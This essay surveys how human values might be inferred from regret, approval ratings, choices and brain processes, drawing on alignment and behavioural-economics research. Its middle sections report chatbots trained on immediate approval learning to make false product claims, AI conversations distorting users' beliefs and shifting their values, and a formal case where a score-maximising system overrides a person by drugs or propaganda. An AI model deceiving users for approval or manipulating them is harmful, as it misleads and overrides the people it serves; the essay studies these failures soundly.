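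One way to check inferred values is to show them to the people they describe. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with an AI companion for about a month, averaging about 160 messages each. A model then used the chats to fill in a standard 57-item values questionnaire for each person. In a two-hour interview, participants examined the system's inferences and its explanations for them. They also compared its chart of their values with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which.

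By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, but 15 preferred the chart from their own answers. If people had picked charts at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues were struck by how persuasive the experience was and warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding to mislead people.

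The blind comparison is the better evidence about accuracy because it keeps the system's persuasiveness out of the judgement. But people may recognise their own questionnaire answers because those answers match how they like to see themselves, so a model's profile that included something true but unwelcome would lose the comparison. If participants are the final judges of the profile, the method cannot correct errors in their self-reports. Otherwise, someone has to specify when the model's profile may override their judgement.

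An interview may also change the values it is supposed to record. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, participants answered a third of the same 57-item questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help participants think and never to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

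Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation shifted towards personal values, mainly achievement and status, and away from social ones such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three models shifted people's values in much the same direction, so comparing results from several AI interviewers might not have revealed the influence. Asking people whether they liked or trusted the assistant would not have revealed it either, because their opinions of the assistant did not predict who shifted. The difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. An interviewer could therefore guard against this particular effect by asking the questions again later, with no conversation beforehand.

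## Regret, approval and other emotional reactions

The question someone is asked can shape their self-report, but regret often arises without anyone asking. Richardson (2025) points out in *An encompassing account of regret* that it can also surprise people by showing them that they cared about something they had never counted among their values. A designer might therefore assume that when people sincerely regret something, or are sincerely glad of it, the feeling shows what they value.

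### What counts as regret

For Richardson, regret is the discomfort we feel when things seem worse, with respect to something we value, than they might have been, so someone can regret having been an only child even though they had no say in it. Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, limits regret to painful self-reproach over one's own bad choice, along with a wish to undo it and an intention to act differently next time. People feel disappointment when an outcome is worse than they expected, and regret when another choice would have brought a better one. Remorse concerns moral wrongs, so a parent who bets a child's college fund at a casino and quadruples it has reason for remorse but not for regret. An observer who treated the two feelings alike would wrongly conclude that the parent wished the money had never been won.

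The rest of this section uses "regret" to mean the emotion. In machine learning, the word also refers to a measure of performance. It is the reward an algorithm could have expected from always making the best choice, minus the reward it can expect from the choices it made. Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg, in *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, use a game in which players repeatedly pick one of three trees, whose fruit is ripe 70%, 50% and 20% of the time. A player who picks the second tree 100 times can expect 50 ripe fruit, compared with 70 from the first, so their regret in the technical sense is 20, however they feel about it.

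### The sword and the phone

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong works out what we can infer from such feelings in a very small example. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy or unhappy with the gift. (Howard would call an unhappy recipient disappointed, since they chose nothing, but Richardson's definition covers the case.) The reward function R has four weights, any of which can be negative.

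| Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| α | Receiving the sword instead of the phone |
| β | Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift |
| γ | Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after receiving the sword |
| δ | Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after receiving the phone |

At this stage the words are actions with no meaning of their own. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", and after the phone it is worth β + δ more.

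Suppose the person always says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. If the planner p is fully rational, the first statement must be worth making and so must the second. That gives β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, or

γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

The anti-rational planner −p always picks the worse action, so both inequalities turn round:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

α appears in neither line because the person has no influence over which gift arrives. Someone who praises every sword and complains about every phone could still prefer phones, as far as their behaviour shows.

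The normative assumption that these expressions of happiness and unhappiness are sincere adds the constraint α ≥ 0 to both cases. We now know that the person likes the sword at least as much as the phone, but not whether they are rational. For example, if α = 2 and β = 0, the person could be rational with γ = 1 and δ = −1, in which case they like the sword and like telling the truth about it. They could also be anti-rational with γ = −1 and δ = 1, in which case they like the sword and want to lie about it, but always fail to.

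The assumption rules out the exact sign reversal of the first reading, in which α would be −2. A helper that mistakenly accepted the second reading would therefore still hand over the sword, but it might also offer to help with the lying.

Armstrong next lets the person act to raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. If they want the sword and try to get it, they cannot be anti-rational about everything, because −p would have avoided the sword. They could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about talking about them. But that planner needs an extra instruction to switch between the two modes, which makes it more complex and therefore less probable.

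Repeating the experiment with other gifts also helps. Each repetition adds to the list of exceptions needed to describe a planner that switches modes arbitrarily between occasions. A person who pursued or avoided gifts at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of matching their stated feelings ten times in a row.

Simplicity could not be used to choose between decompositions before, because reversing every sign added almost no complexity. It can help here because the assumption fixes the sign of α, so a decomposition that treats the person as anti-rational needs extra complexity elsewhere. The amount still depends on the programming language used to measure it.

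### When regret misleads

Armstrong says the assumption "kinda" gives a good definition of what people value. Someone who wanted the sword may warmly thank a beloved but formal relative for the phone. Richardson mentions the human resources officer who regrets to inform an applicant that they did not get the job, but who may not feel any regret or think the news regrettable. One could add exceptions for politeness, but a long list of them undermines the appeal to simplicity that made the botched liar improbable. Armstrong suggests asking people when regret tends to be genuine, or looking for its signs in the brain and body, but either method would need its own assumption.

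Sincere regret can also follow a good decision. In Howard's example, someone sells a lottery ticket for $20, and it wins. The ticket had a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars, so it was worth $10 on average and selling it was a good decision. Howard thinks the seller is right to regret it anyway. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson disagrees, because he thinks regret exists to make people change how they act, and here there is nothing to change. If Howard is right, the regret is evidence that the seller would rather have the million, which is a fact about R, but it reveals no fault in p. A helper that treated every regret as a sign of error would steer people away from good bets that happened to lose.

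Regret does not always reveal an overall preference either. Richardson discusses the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who doubts that he would have had a better life as a doctor or a poet but still feels a sense of loss when he imagines it. Richardson counts this as regret, on an account where things only have to be worse in *some* respect the person values. If so, Setiya's feeling shows that he sees something good in medicine and poetry, but not that he ought to have gone to medical school. Inferring α ≥ 0 from "unhappy with the phone" has the same weakness, because the person may miss the sword's glamour but need the phone more.

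A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice. We could learn nothing about this person's preferences from their regret. Suppose an ordinary person regrets 40% of the choices that went against their values and 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, regret then multiplies the odds that a choice went against their values by 0.40/0.05 = 8. For someone who regrets everything, the multiplier is 1. Milder versions of the disorder are common. Howard points out that buying a house and renting one are both expensive and stressful, so a person may expect to regret either choice.

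With the same invented rates, the absence of regret multiplies the odds by only 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so it is much weaker evidence than regret. Howard similarly suggests that, because people adapt to their circumstances and protect themselves from self-blame, their testimony may deserve more trust when they consistently regret something than when they endorse it. Howard adds that psychologists have not explored this asymmetry much.

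Contentment is even weaker evidence of a person's values if they have never tried the alternatives. The player who stayed with the second tree has no reason to regret it, because they never saw what the first tree would have given. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people also avoid exploring in order to avoid regret. In their own experiment, players asked about regret early in the game did worse than those asked later or not at all. A person may therefore have few regrets because they tried little.

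Armstrong worries that a system built on this assumption alone would simply minimize regret. On Richardson's account, regret is discomfort at a comparison between how things are and how they might have been, so a system could remove it by changing what the person values or what they believe is settled or possible. If a person smokes every day and says they want to quit, a regret minimizer could help them stop, but it could also persuade them that stopping was never possible or that they do not really mind. Howard distinguishes preferring not to regret what one does from preferring not to do what one will regret. For someone with only the first preference, antidepressants would work as well as a better decision. Using regret as evidence of value assumes that the second preference is the one that matters, but a machine that scores itself on how much regret people express is optimizing for the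 first.

### Regret that has not happened yet

A helper often has to act before anyone can regret the result, so it would have to rely on predicted regret. Howard asks whether such a prediction gives a person a reason to choose differently. Suppose 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it. That is worth knowing because it suggests something is wrong with the car. But if the buyers regret how fast it loses value, and you have already taken this into account or do not care about it, the figure gives you no further reason to avoid the car. On this view, predicted regret counts only as evidence of something that already matters to you.

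Howard thinks this view fails for choices that change what people care about. Some patients with recurrent lymphoma choose very intense chemotherapy followed by a stem cell transplant, because they see death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not consent to it again, although they had known it would be painful and most had been through chemotherapy before. Perhaps they had always valued comfort over a chance of survival and misjudged their own priorities. Perhaps they were right about their priorities but could not imagine the ordeal. Or perhaps the ordeal changed their priorities. The regret is the same in all three cases, but the first reading puts an error in p, the second puts a false belief there, and the third makes R different before and after the treatment.

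Howard concludes that predicted regret does not prove that a choice would be a mistake, but is still useful in such cases because it makes people face how their values may change in ways they cannot foresee. This is sensible advice for a patient, but it makes regret less reliable for identifying R. If the choice changed R, later regret reflects the later R, and a designer needs a further assumption about whether a helper should serve the earlier or the later one.

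Predicted regret can also push people towards worse outcomes. Howard cites research in which parents who were reluctant to vaccinate were more likely than others to expect to feel worse if a vaccine harmed their child than if not vaccinating led to similarly serious harm. If illness is the likelier harm, parents who act to avoid that regret put their child in more danger.

People are not very accurate at predicting how much regret they will feel, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that subway riders expected to feel much more regret if they narrowly missed a train than if they clearly missed it. Riders who had actually missed a train reported no such difference. The same pattern appeared in a contest. The researchers suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than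 they realize, and may be going to unnecessary lengths to avoid regret.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that the losers in that contest had received a consolation prize, so they ran a similar one without it. Students ranked household products by price twice, then chose the ranking they trusted more. Some learned that the other ranking was correct and that they had therefore missed $10. They marked their regret at 145 millimetres on a 225-millimetre line, compared with 104 for students who only imagined this result and 87 for students who played for real but had to predict their regret. In a card game afterwards, 78% of the students who had lost narrowly declined a risky extra card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined the loss.

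The size of this effect is uncertain. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 students who experienced the narrow loss because those students suspected a trick or doubted that the money was real. The excluded students averaged 95, and including them would have lowered the group's average to about 125. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports errors in both directions. People who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted, while students who got better marks than expected felt marginally more regret than they had predicted. A helper therefore could not correct people's forecasts by scaling them all down.

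### Approval before and after the consequences

Developers who train language models on people's ratings collect one emotional reaction, approval, on a much larger scale. They treat approval as evidence of what people value, and raters usually give it immediately, before anyone has acted on the answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this can go wrong. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so a person who rates the advice at once is really rating their own forecast. Let U(s) be how good things are for the person in the state of the world s, and z their state of mind after talking to the chatbot. Leaving out some detail, the two kinds of approval measure

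approval at once: the average of U(s), with s drawn from what the person believes given z;

approval in hindsight: the average of U(s), with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

A chatbot can raise a user's immediate approval by changing what the user believes without changing the world. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has the resolution they need and −1 if it does not. If the chatbot convinces them that there is a 90% chance it does, they rate the advice at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the true chance is 20%, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. In simulated shopping, models that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate approval learned to make false claims of this kind.

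Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate the purchase and its result, show these to the evaluator, and only then ask for a rating. The simulation can be inaccurate, but its outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading them about the product. During training, the evaluator was another language model playing the shopper. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

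| Result | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on hindsight approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing (a score of 0). Among that chatbot's users, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

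This is good evidence that hindsight helps when someone had a false belief about a fact that later comes to light. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because the experimenters told participants what to want and then told them whether they had got it. The participants' priorities also stayed the same, whereas the lymphoma patients' priorities may have changed.

In real use, people may never discover the fact. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to make judgments or take actions that did not reflect their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average.

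Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed said they still believed it and expressed no regret, even when they had lost money or relationships. Asking this second group for approval in hindsight would have reinforced the error. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so the study may have missed some. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case part of what looks like a distortion would belong in R.

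### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

Hindsight also depends on memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so he feels no regret and is indifferent between the toasters the next morning. His choices therefore reveal no preference, even though the toaster that shocks him is plainly worse for him.

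*Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels, and *decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility can be measured in two ways. *Instant utility* is how the person reports feeling at each moment of the experience, and *remembered utility* is how they rate the whole episode afterwards. If the two measures always agreed, a designer could use whichever was easier to collect.

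In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Of the 21 people who reported less pain during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, under which people remember an episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst moment and its end. For those 21 people, average pain was 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If pain peaked at 8.5, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5, even though the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. When people compared descriptions of two such trials side by side, they almost always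 chose the one with less pain.

Duration hardly affected memory in hospital either. Patients having a colonoscopy reported their pain every minute and later rated the total pain. Their later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied a great deal. Their doctors' opinions on whether they should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to length, so consulting the doctors would not have corrected the patients' neglect of duration.

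In a larger trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. A designer would count the extra minute as a harm when relying on instant utility but as a benefit when relying on remembered utility. It might also benefit patients by making them more willing to return for examinations they needed, as the researchers hoped.

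These findings are consistent with the shopping experiment, because "at the time" means different things in the two cases. A shopper's immediate rating is a guess about a television they have not yet watched, whereas a patient's report in the twelfth minute describes pain they are feeling then. Waiting lets the shopper learn what the television is like to watch, but it makes the patient lose information about how long the pain lasted.

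To compare whole episodes without relying on memory, Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up instant utility over time, after rescaling it if necessary. The total does not depend on the order of the moments, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well is worth the same as one made of the same moments in reverse, though many people would disagree. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with two of the principles behind this sum: that every period of time counts equally, and that the value of one part does not depend on the others.

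Kahneman and colleagues also say their theory applies only where someone has separately judged experience to be the right standard, which is a normative assumption. They suspect that some addicts do not regret their addiction because they remember the intense pleasure and neglect how long the milder misery lasted. A designer who relies on regret would accept these addicts' judgment, while one who adds up their pleasure and misery over time might overrule it.

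## Trusting choices made in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations

Most people choose better in some situations than in others. A designer could therefore count choices as evidence of a person's values only where mistakes are unlikely, and extrapolate from those choices to everything else. This assumes less than saying people are roughly competent everywhere, because it allows for someone who chooses sandwiches well but mortgages very badly.

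Under this assumption, the planner p picks the option that R ranks highest in easy situations, whatever R is. This excludes the sign reversal and any planner that ignores R. It does not settle what people value in difficult situations, and someone still has to decide which situations are easy.

### Three criteria that conflict

Simple choices have few options and clear results, so people have less to misunderstand. Familiar choices give people a chance to learn. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) cite credit card records in which new customers paid four times as much in fees as customers with at least four years' experience. The researchers infer that the new customers had not yet learned to manage their accounts, not that they preferred to pay late, and give more weight to experienced customers' choices. Low-stakes choices put people under less pressure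 and come up often.

These criteria often conflict. People pay little attention when the stakes are low. Putting off joining a pension plan for one more day is a simple, familiar choice that costs almost nothing, so people make it again the next day, and the total cost can be large. High stakes attract attention, but many high-stakes choices come up only once, and a middle-aged worker gets no feedback on whether she is saving enough.

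Familiarity can even cause mistakes. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Crossing a road is simple and familiar, and their habit puts them in danger. Bernheim also points out that people may understand a choice only when it is presented in an unusual way. Even if we counted only the simplest choices, those between two options, they could still be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

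### When choices and preferences come apart

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which they expect choices to diverge from people's true interests. Most of their examples concern American workplace retirement plans.

| Condition | Why choices may mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | People put off deciding, or take the default as advice | At four companies, 25–43% of new staff had joined the plan after six months if they had to sign up, and 86–96% if they had to opt out |
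| Complexity | People delay, avoid complicated options or misjudge them | Plans offering ten more funds had participation rates 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower |
| Limited personal experience | People get little feedback on their own choices | When Enron's collapse wiped out its employees' holdings of company stock, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own |
| Marketing by third parties | Sellers influence what people want or believe | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold |
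| Choices over time | A plan can look good in advance and bad when the time comes | If everything later counts half, an effort of 4 for a benefit of 6 is worth −2 + 3 = 1 in advance and −4 + 3 = −1 on the day |

The effect of defaults is the hardest to explain by differences in values, because similar employees faced the same options. It shows that at least one default leads many people to a result they would not otherwise choose, but it does not show which default does so. When a company required new staff to decide within 30 days, enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. Beshears and colleagues think such active decisions may be more reliable. But a pension decision in the first month of a job is still complex and unfamiliar. Saving for retirement can meet all five conditions, so a designer who excluded every suspect choice might have no direct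 evidence about one of the decisions people most need help with.

### Excluding a choice without knowing the person's values

It would be circular to define mistakes as choices that go against someone's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) start by respecting every choice. Under their rule, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If someone would sell a mug for $3 in some conditions but holds out for $5 in others, the rule places the mug's value to them between $3 and $5 but doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

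Excluding suspect choices can narrow this range. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a choice when there is evidence, separate from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood their options. In his 2016 restatement, Bernheim calls such a choice a mistake only if the person would also pick a different available option in a setting where they understood the options correctly.

One of his examples compares two investments. The first puts $10 into an account that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the second pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 24. But someone who doesn't understand compound interest might add 60 cents a day and expect only $19 from the first. Suppose this person would pay up to $20 for the second investment and $16 for the first (these two prices are invented). If a test confirms that they don't understand compound interest, we can exclude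 their choices about the first investment and keep those about the second. The first investment is then also worth $20 to them, so turning it down at $18 costs them $2. We don't need to know beforehand how patient they are, so the same method works for someone who would pay only $12 for the second investment.

A difference between people's choices in two situations does not by itself show that either choice is a mistake. Bernheim discusses a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated purchases made without tax on the label as mistaken, yet their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that the tax-inclusive labels may have made shoppers think about giving money to the government, which could affect how they felt about the purchase. In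 that case, neither choice need be a mistake.

### Finding mistakes with small bets

Bets can reveal a false belief, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's example of a woman who thinks tails is due after a run of heads. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a way to measure such a belief exactly. The person names a cut-off q, and a computer then draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q, the person bets on tails and has a 1 − r chance of winning $1 if tails comes up. Otherwise, they bet on heads and have an r chance of winning $1 if heads comes up.

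If the person thinks tails has probability b, they expect to win with probability b(1 − r) by betting on tails and (1 − b)r by betting on heads. The first is larger exactly when b > r, so their best cut-off is q = b.

Suppose they name 0.55 after six heads in a row, and the computer draws r = 0.52. They bet on tails because they think it gives them a 0.55 × 0.48 ≈ 26% chance of winning, compared with 0.45 × 0.52 ≈ 23% for heads. The coin is fair, so the true chances are 24% for tails and 26% for heads. Betting on tails is therefore a mistake if, as before, a dollar is worth the same to them however the coin lands. That would not hold for an investor betting on the stock market, who would need the money more if the market fell.

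Kőszegi and Rabin also apply their penny test, in which people bet on their own later choices, to hunger. In their example, a woman bets that she will later order a full meal if she is hungry when she bets, and a starter if she is not. Her order depends only on how hungry she is when she places it. The bet must be small, because a large one would give her a reason to change her order.

Kőszegi and Rabin would trust a person's choices about the situation she is in, so they would learn her preferences about eating when hungry from choices she makes while hungry, and her preferences about eating when full from choices she makes while full. To compare the two, they would ask how much of something unrelated to hunger, such as retirement savings, she would give up for a larger meal in each case. If she would give up $9 when hungry and $2 when full (invented figures), the larger meal does her more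 good when she is hungry.

In other cases it is unclear whether to trust the choice made in the situation or the one made beforehand. For example, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without anaesthetic but asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she wanted a natural birth and lacked the self-control to go through with it. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish these explanations. This could help if they are the only two possibilities, but one could always construct other combinations of values and mistakes that fit the new behaviour.

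Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices that addicts make in the presence of things they associate with the drug, citing evidence that the drug distorts how the brain predicts rewards. For a daily smoker who says they want to quit, this would mean giving more weight to a decision to leave their cigarettes at home than to a decision to light up when they see the packet. But people may also choose badly when they feel no craving. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts failed to predict their own cravings despite years of experience. When asked what they would pay for a future dose of a substitute, those whose craving had been satisfied offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, even though the dose and the future situation were the same.

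### Is a list of suspect conditions a theory of error?

Listing the situations in which people choose badly requires assumptions about how they go wrong, so the approach might seem to bring back Christiano's problem of writing down a model of human error.

Bernheim replies that we can check for some errors independently. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box of pears because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. If we ask her what is in the box before she opens it and she says bananas, we know her choice rested on a false belief. If she only says afterwards that she would have been happier with the red box, which contains apples, she may just have changed her mind. Eye-tracking could also show that people do not read to the end of a long list. These checks do not require a view about which fruit is best or a full model of how Norma's memory works.

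Testing people's understanding before trusting their choices works well where the error concerns a fact, but passing a test does not show that someone used what they knew. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi taught people about compound interest and found that their understanding improved. The participants' valuations of investments also moved in the right direction on average, but they were no better off overall, because the lesson's motivational rhetoric had changed their behaviour rather than its explanations. Passing the test would therefore not have been enough reason for a designer to trust their investment choices.

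A test of knowledge also cannot show that a well-informed choice expresses what someone values. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that Norman prefers salad but, out of habit, never orders it. Bernheim would reject this claim if no setting could break the habit, because he worries that economists could otherwise attribute any preference to anyone. His rule is sensible, but it is a normative assumption, because a planner could in principle distort Norman's choices in every situation.

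The rule also does not settle which choice to trust in cases of temptation. Someone who knows all about donuts may plan in the morning to avoid them and then eat them at lunch. If neither choice involves a factual error, the rule keeps both as evidence, even though they conflict. Many economists would trust the morning choice, but Bernheim thinks one could equally argue that people appreciate rewards properly only in the moment and think about them too abstractly in advance. He prefers to leave the question open.

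### From small purchases to a pension

A designer who has a set of trustworthy choices still needs to extrapolate from them. Beck (2024) describes how economists do this by fitting a utility function to the choices they have observed and applying it to new contexts. For example, Song (2015) measured people's attitudes to risk and delay in simple experiments and used the results to evaluate how much they were saving for retirement.

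Here is an invented example. Someone buys a $200 appliance that has a 5% chance of breaking, and will pay at most $15 for a warranty that would replace it. The average loss is only $10, so they seem to dislike risk. A standard way to represent this is to say that an extra x dollars are worth

v(x) = −e^(−ax)

to them, where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. They are indifferent about the warranty at $15 when e^(15a) = 0.95 + 0.05e^(200a), which gives a ≈ 0.0041.

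If a pension has an even chance of paying $20,000 or $40,000 a year, the same function implies that the person would rather have a guaranteed $20,170 a year, which is hard to believe. Perhaps they overestimated how often appliances break. If they thought the chance was 7.5%, the warranty was worth $15 to them without any dislike of risk. Without that dislike, they would value the uncertain pension at its average, $30,000 a year. The purchase was simple and cheap, but these two explanations of it lead to pension values that differ by almost $10,000 a year.

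Applying preferences from one setting to another therefore assumes that the same function describes what the person values in both. Bernheim calls assumptions of this kind "heroic" because the tasks are so different. Inferring someone's choice about chemotherapy from their choice of headache pills would also require assuming that severe illness does not change their priorities. One proposal for combining a person's preferences gives less weight to those about extreme hypothetical situations, where such extrapolations are weakest.

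Another possibility is to make the difficult choice easier. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norman saves nothing if left alone, 10% of his income after seeing advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships, and 8% after an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything. If Norman understood the explanation, Bernheim would trust the 8% choice and exclude the other two. But neutral advice may be hard to give. Rahman and colleagues found that talking to AI models shifted people's reported values even when the models had instructions not to promote any.

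### Manipulated choices

The extreme case of a choice to exclude is one that someone else has engineered. Armstrong and Mindermann model this in an appendix. An AI system can leave a person alone to perfectly pursue a reward function R, or override them, for example with drugs or propaganda, so that they perfectly pursue another reward function, Rᵃ, which the system has chosen. Three decompositions fit the person's behaviour in both conditions.

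| What the person values | What the planner does after the override | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| R when left alone, Rᵃ after the override | Pursues what the person values | The person still does what they want |
| R when left alone, Rᵃ after the override | Pursues Rᵃ regardless | The system took control, but happens to make the person do what they want |
| R throughout | Pursues Rᵃ regardless | The system makes the person act against their values |

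The formalism can therefore describe manipulation, but the data do not require that description. A designer who excludes choices made after the override removes the evidence that the person values Rᵃ. To conclude that the person still values R, the designer must also extrapolate from how they behaved when left alone. The designer has to decide which condition deserves trust, because the behaviour doesn't show this.

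Treating the first two interpretations as very unlikely may not be enough. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability to the interpretation that the person would value Rᵃ after an override. Leaving them alone scores 50 whichever interpretation is right. The system can choose an Rᵃ that is very easy to satisfy, so that the override scores 100 if they value Rᵃ and 49.8 if they still value R. The expected score from overriding them is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 ≈ 50.3, so a system that maximises expected score will override them.

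Excluding that possibility altogether would not protect people who make mistakes. If someone pursues R imperfectly, the system can raise its score by taking control and making them pursue R perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override by how far the person's resulting behaviour falls short according to R, so failing to correct the person, rather than taking control, counts as an override. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

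## Reading values from brain processes

Choices, self-reports and expressions of regret are all behaviour, so the result that any reward function fits any policy applies to all of them. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove this only for policies, and two people could have the same policy but different brains. If a person's values depend on how their brain produces the behaviour, examining the brain might show which decomposition is right. The normative assumption is that certain brain processes represent some things as better than others, and that these representations are the person's values.

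### A poker hand with two explanations

Armstrong's *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, describes a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice (not the Alice who ate the donuts) holds four tens in the last round, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has raised the stakes and played very confidently throughout. Alice can call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand).

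She may want the money, or she may want to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive if he wins. If she judges the hand by the cards, she will expect to win almost certainly, but if she judges it by Bob's confidence, she will think he probably has the pair he needs. So if she calls, either she wants the money and expects to win, or she wants to take Bob home and expects to lose.

Observing Alice at other times might not help. If she mainly wanted Bob, she could have played hard earlier so he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. She also has reasons to lie about attraction and poker. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that in practice we could probably tell what she wants from how she responds to flirting or what she says to close friends, but only by relying on assumptions about what people are like.

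*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* therefore supposes that we can see the algorithm in Alice's head. It computes

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

where h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's cards are random, h₂ is a number based on how Bob is behaving, and a is the weight she puts on the cards. She then compares P with 0.55. The table uses invented values of 0.99 for h₁ and 0.20 for h₂.

| Weight on the cards (a) | Rule | P | Action | Natural reading |
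|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call if P is above 0.55 | 0.99 | Calls | Wants to win and expects to |
| 0 | Call if P is above 0.55 | 0.20 | Folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| 1 | Call if P is below 0.55 | 0.99 | Folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| 0 | Call if P is below 0.55 | 0.20 | Calls | Wants to lose and expects to |

The first and last algorithms both call, but an observer who could read the weight and the rule could tell them apart.

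This works only if h₂ estimates Alice's chance of winning. Suppose she thinks Bob habitually bluffs by looking confident when his cards are poor. A low h₂ would then mean that she expects to win. The algorithm in the second row would be the same, but she would be folding in order to lose.

### What the internal symbols mean

The *symbol grounding* problem is the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for something in the world. *Part II* suggests two kinds of evidence that h₂ estimates who has the better hand. One would be that h₂ changes in the right direction with experience, so that Alice becomes more pessimistic about similar behaviour after Bob turns out to have had good cards. The other would be that h₂ rises when her own cards are better.

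These tests can fail even when the label is right. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives Alice a one-word clue to help her pick the right card. He says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", but her model of his associations puts "New York" closest, perhaps because it is on the coast. Suppose every correction makes that model worse. By the learning test, she might seem to be trying to lose. But if it belongs to a larger model that becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it is more natural to say that she is trying to win and understands him badly. An observer has to weigh how a component learns against how it relates to the other components.

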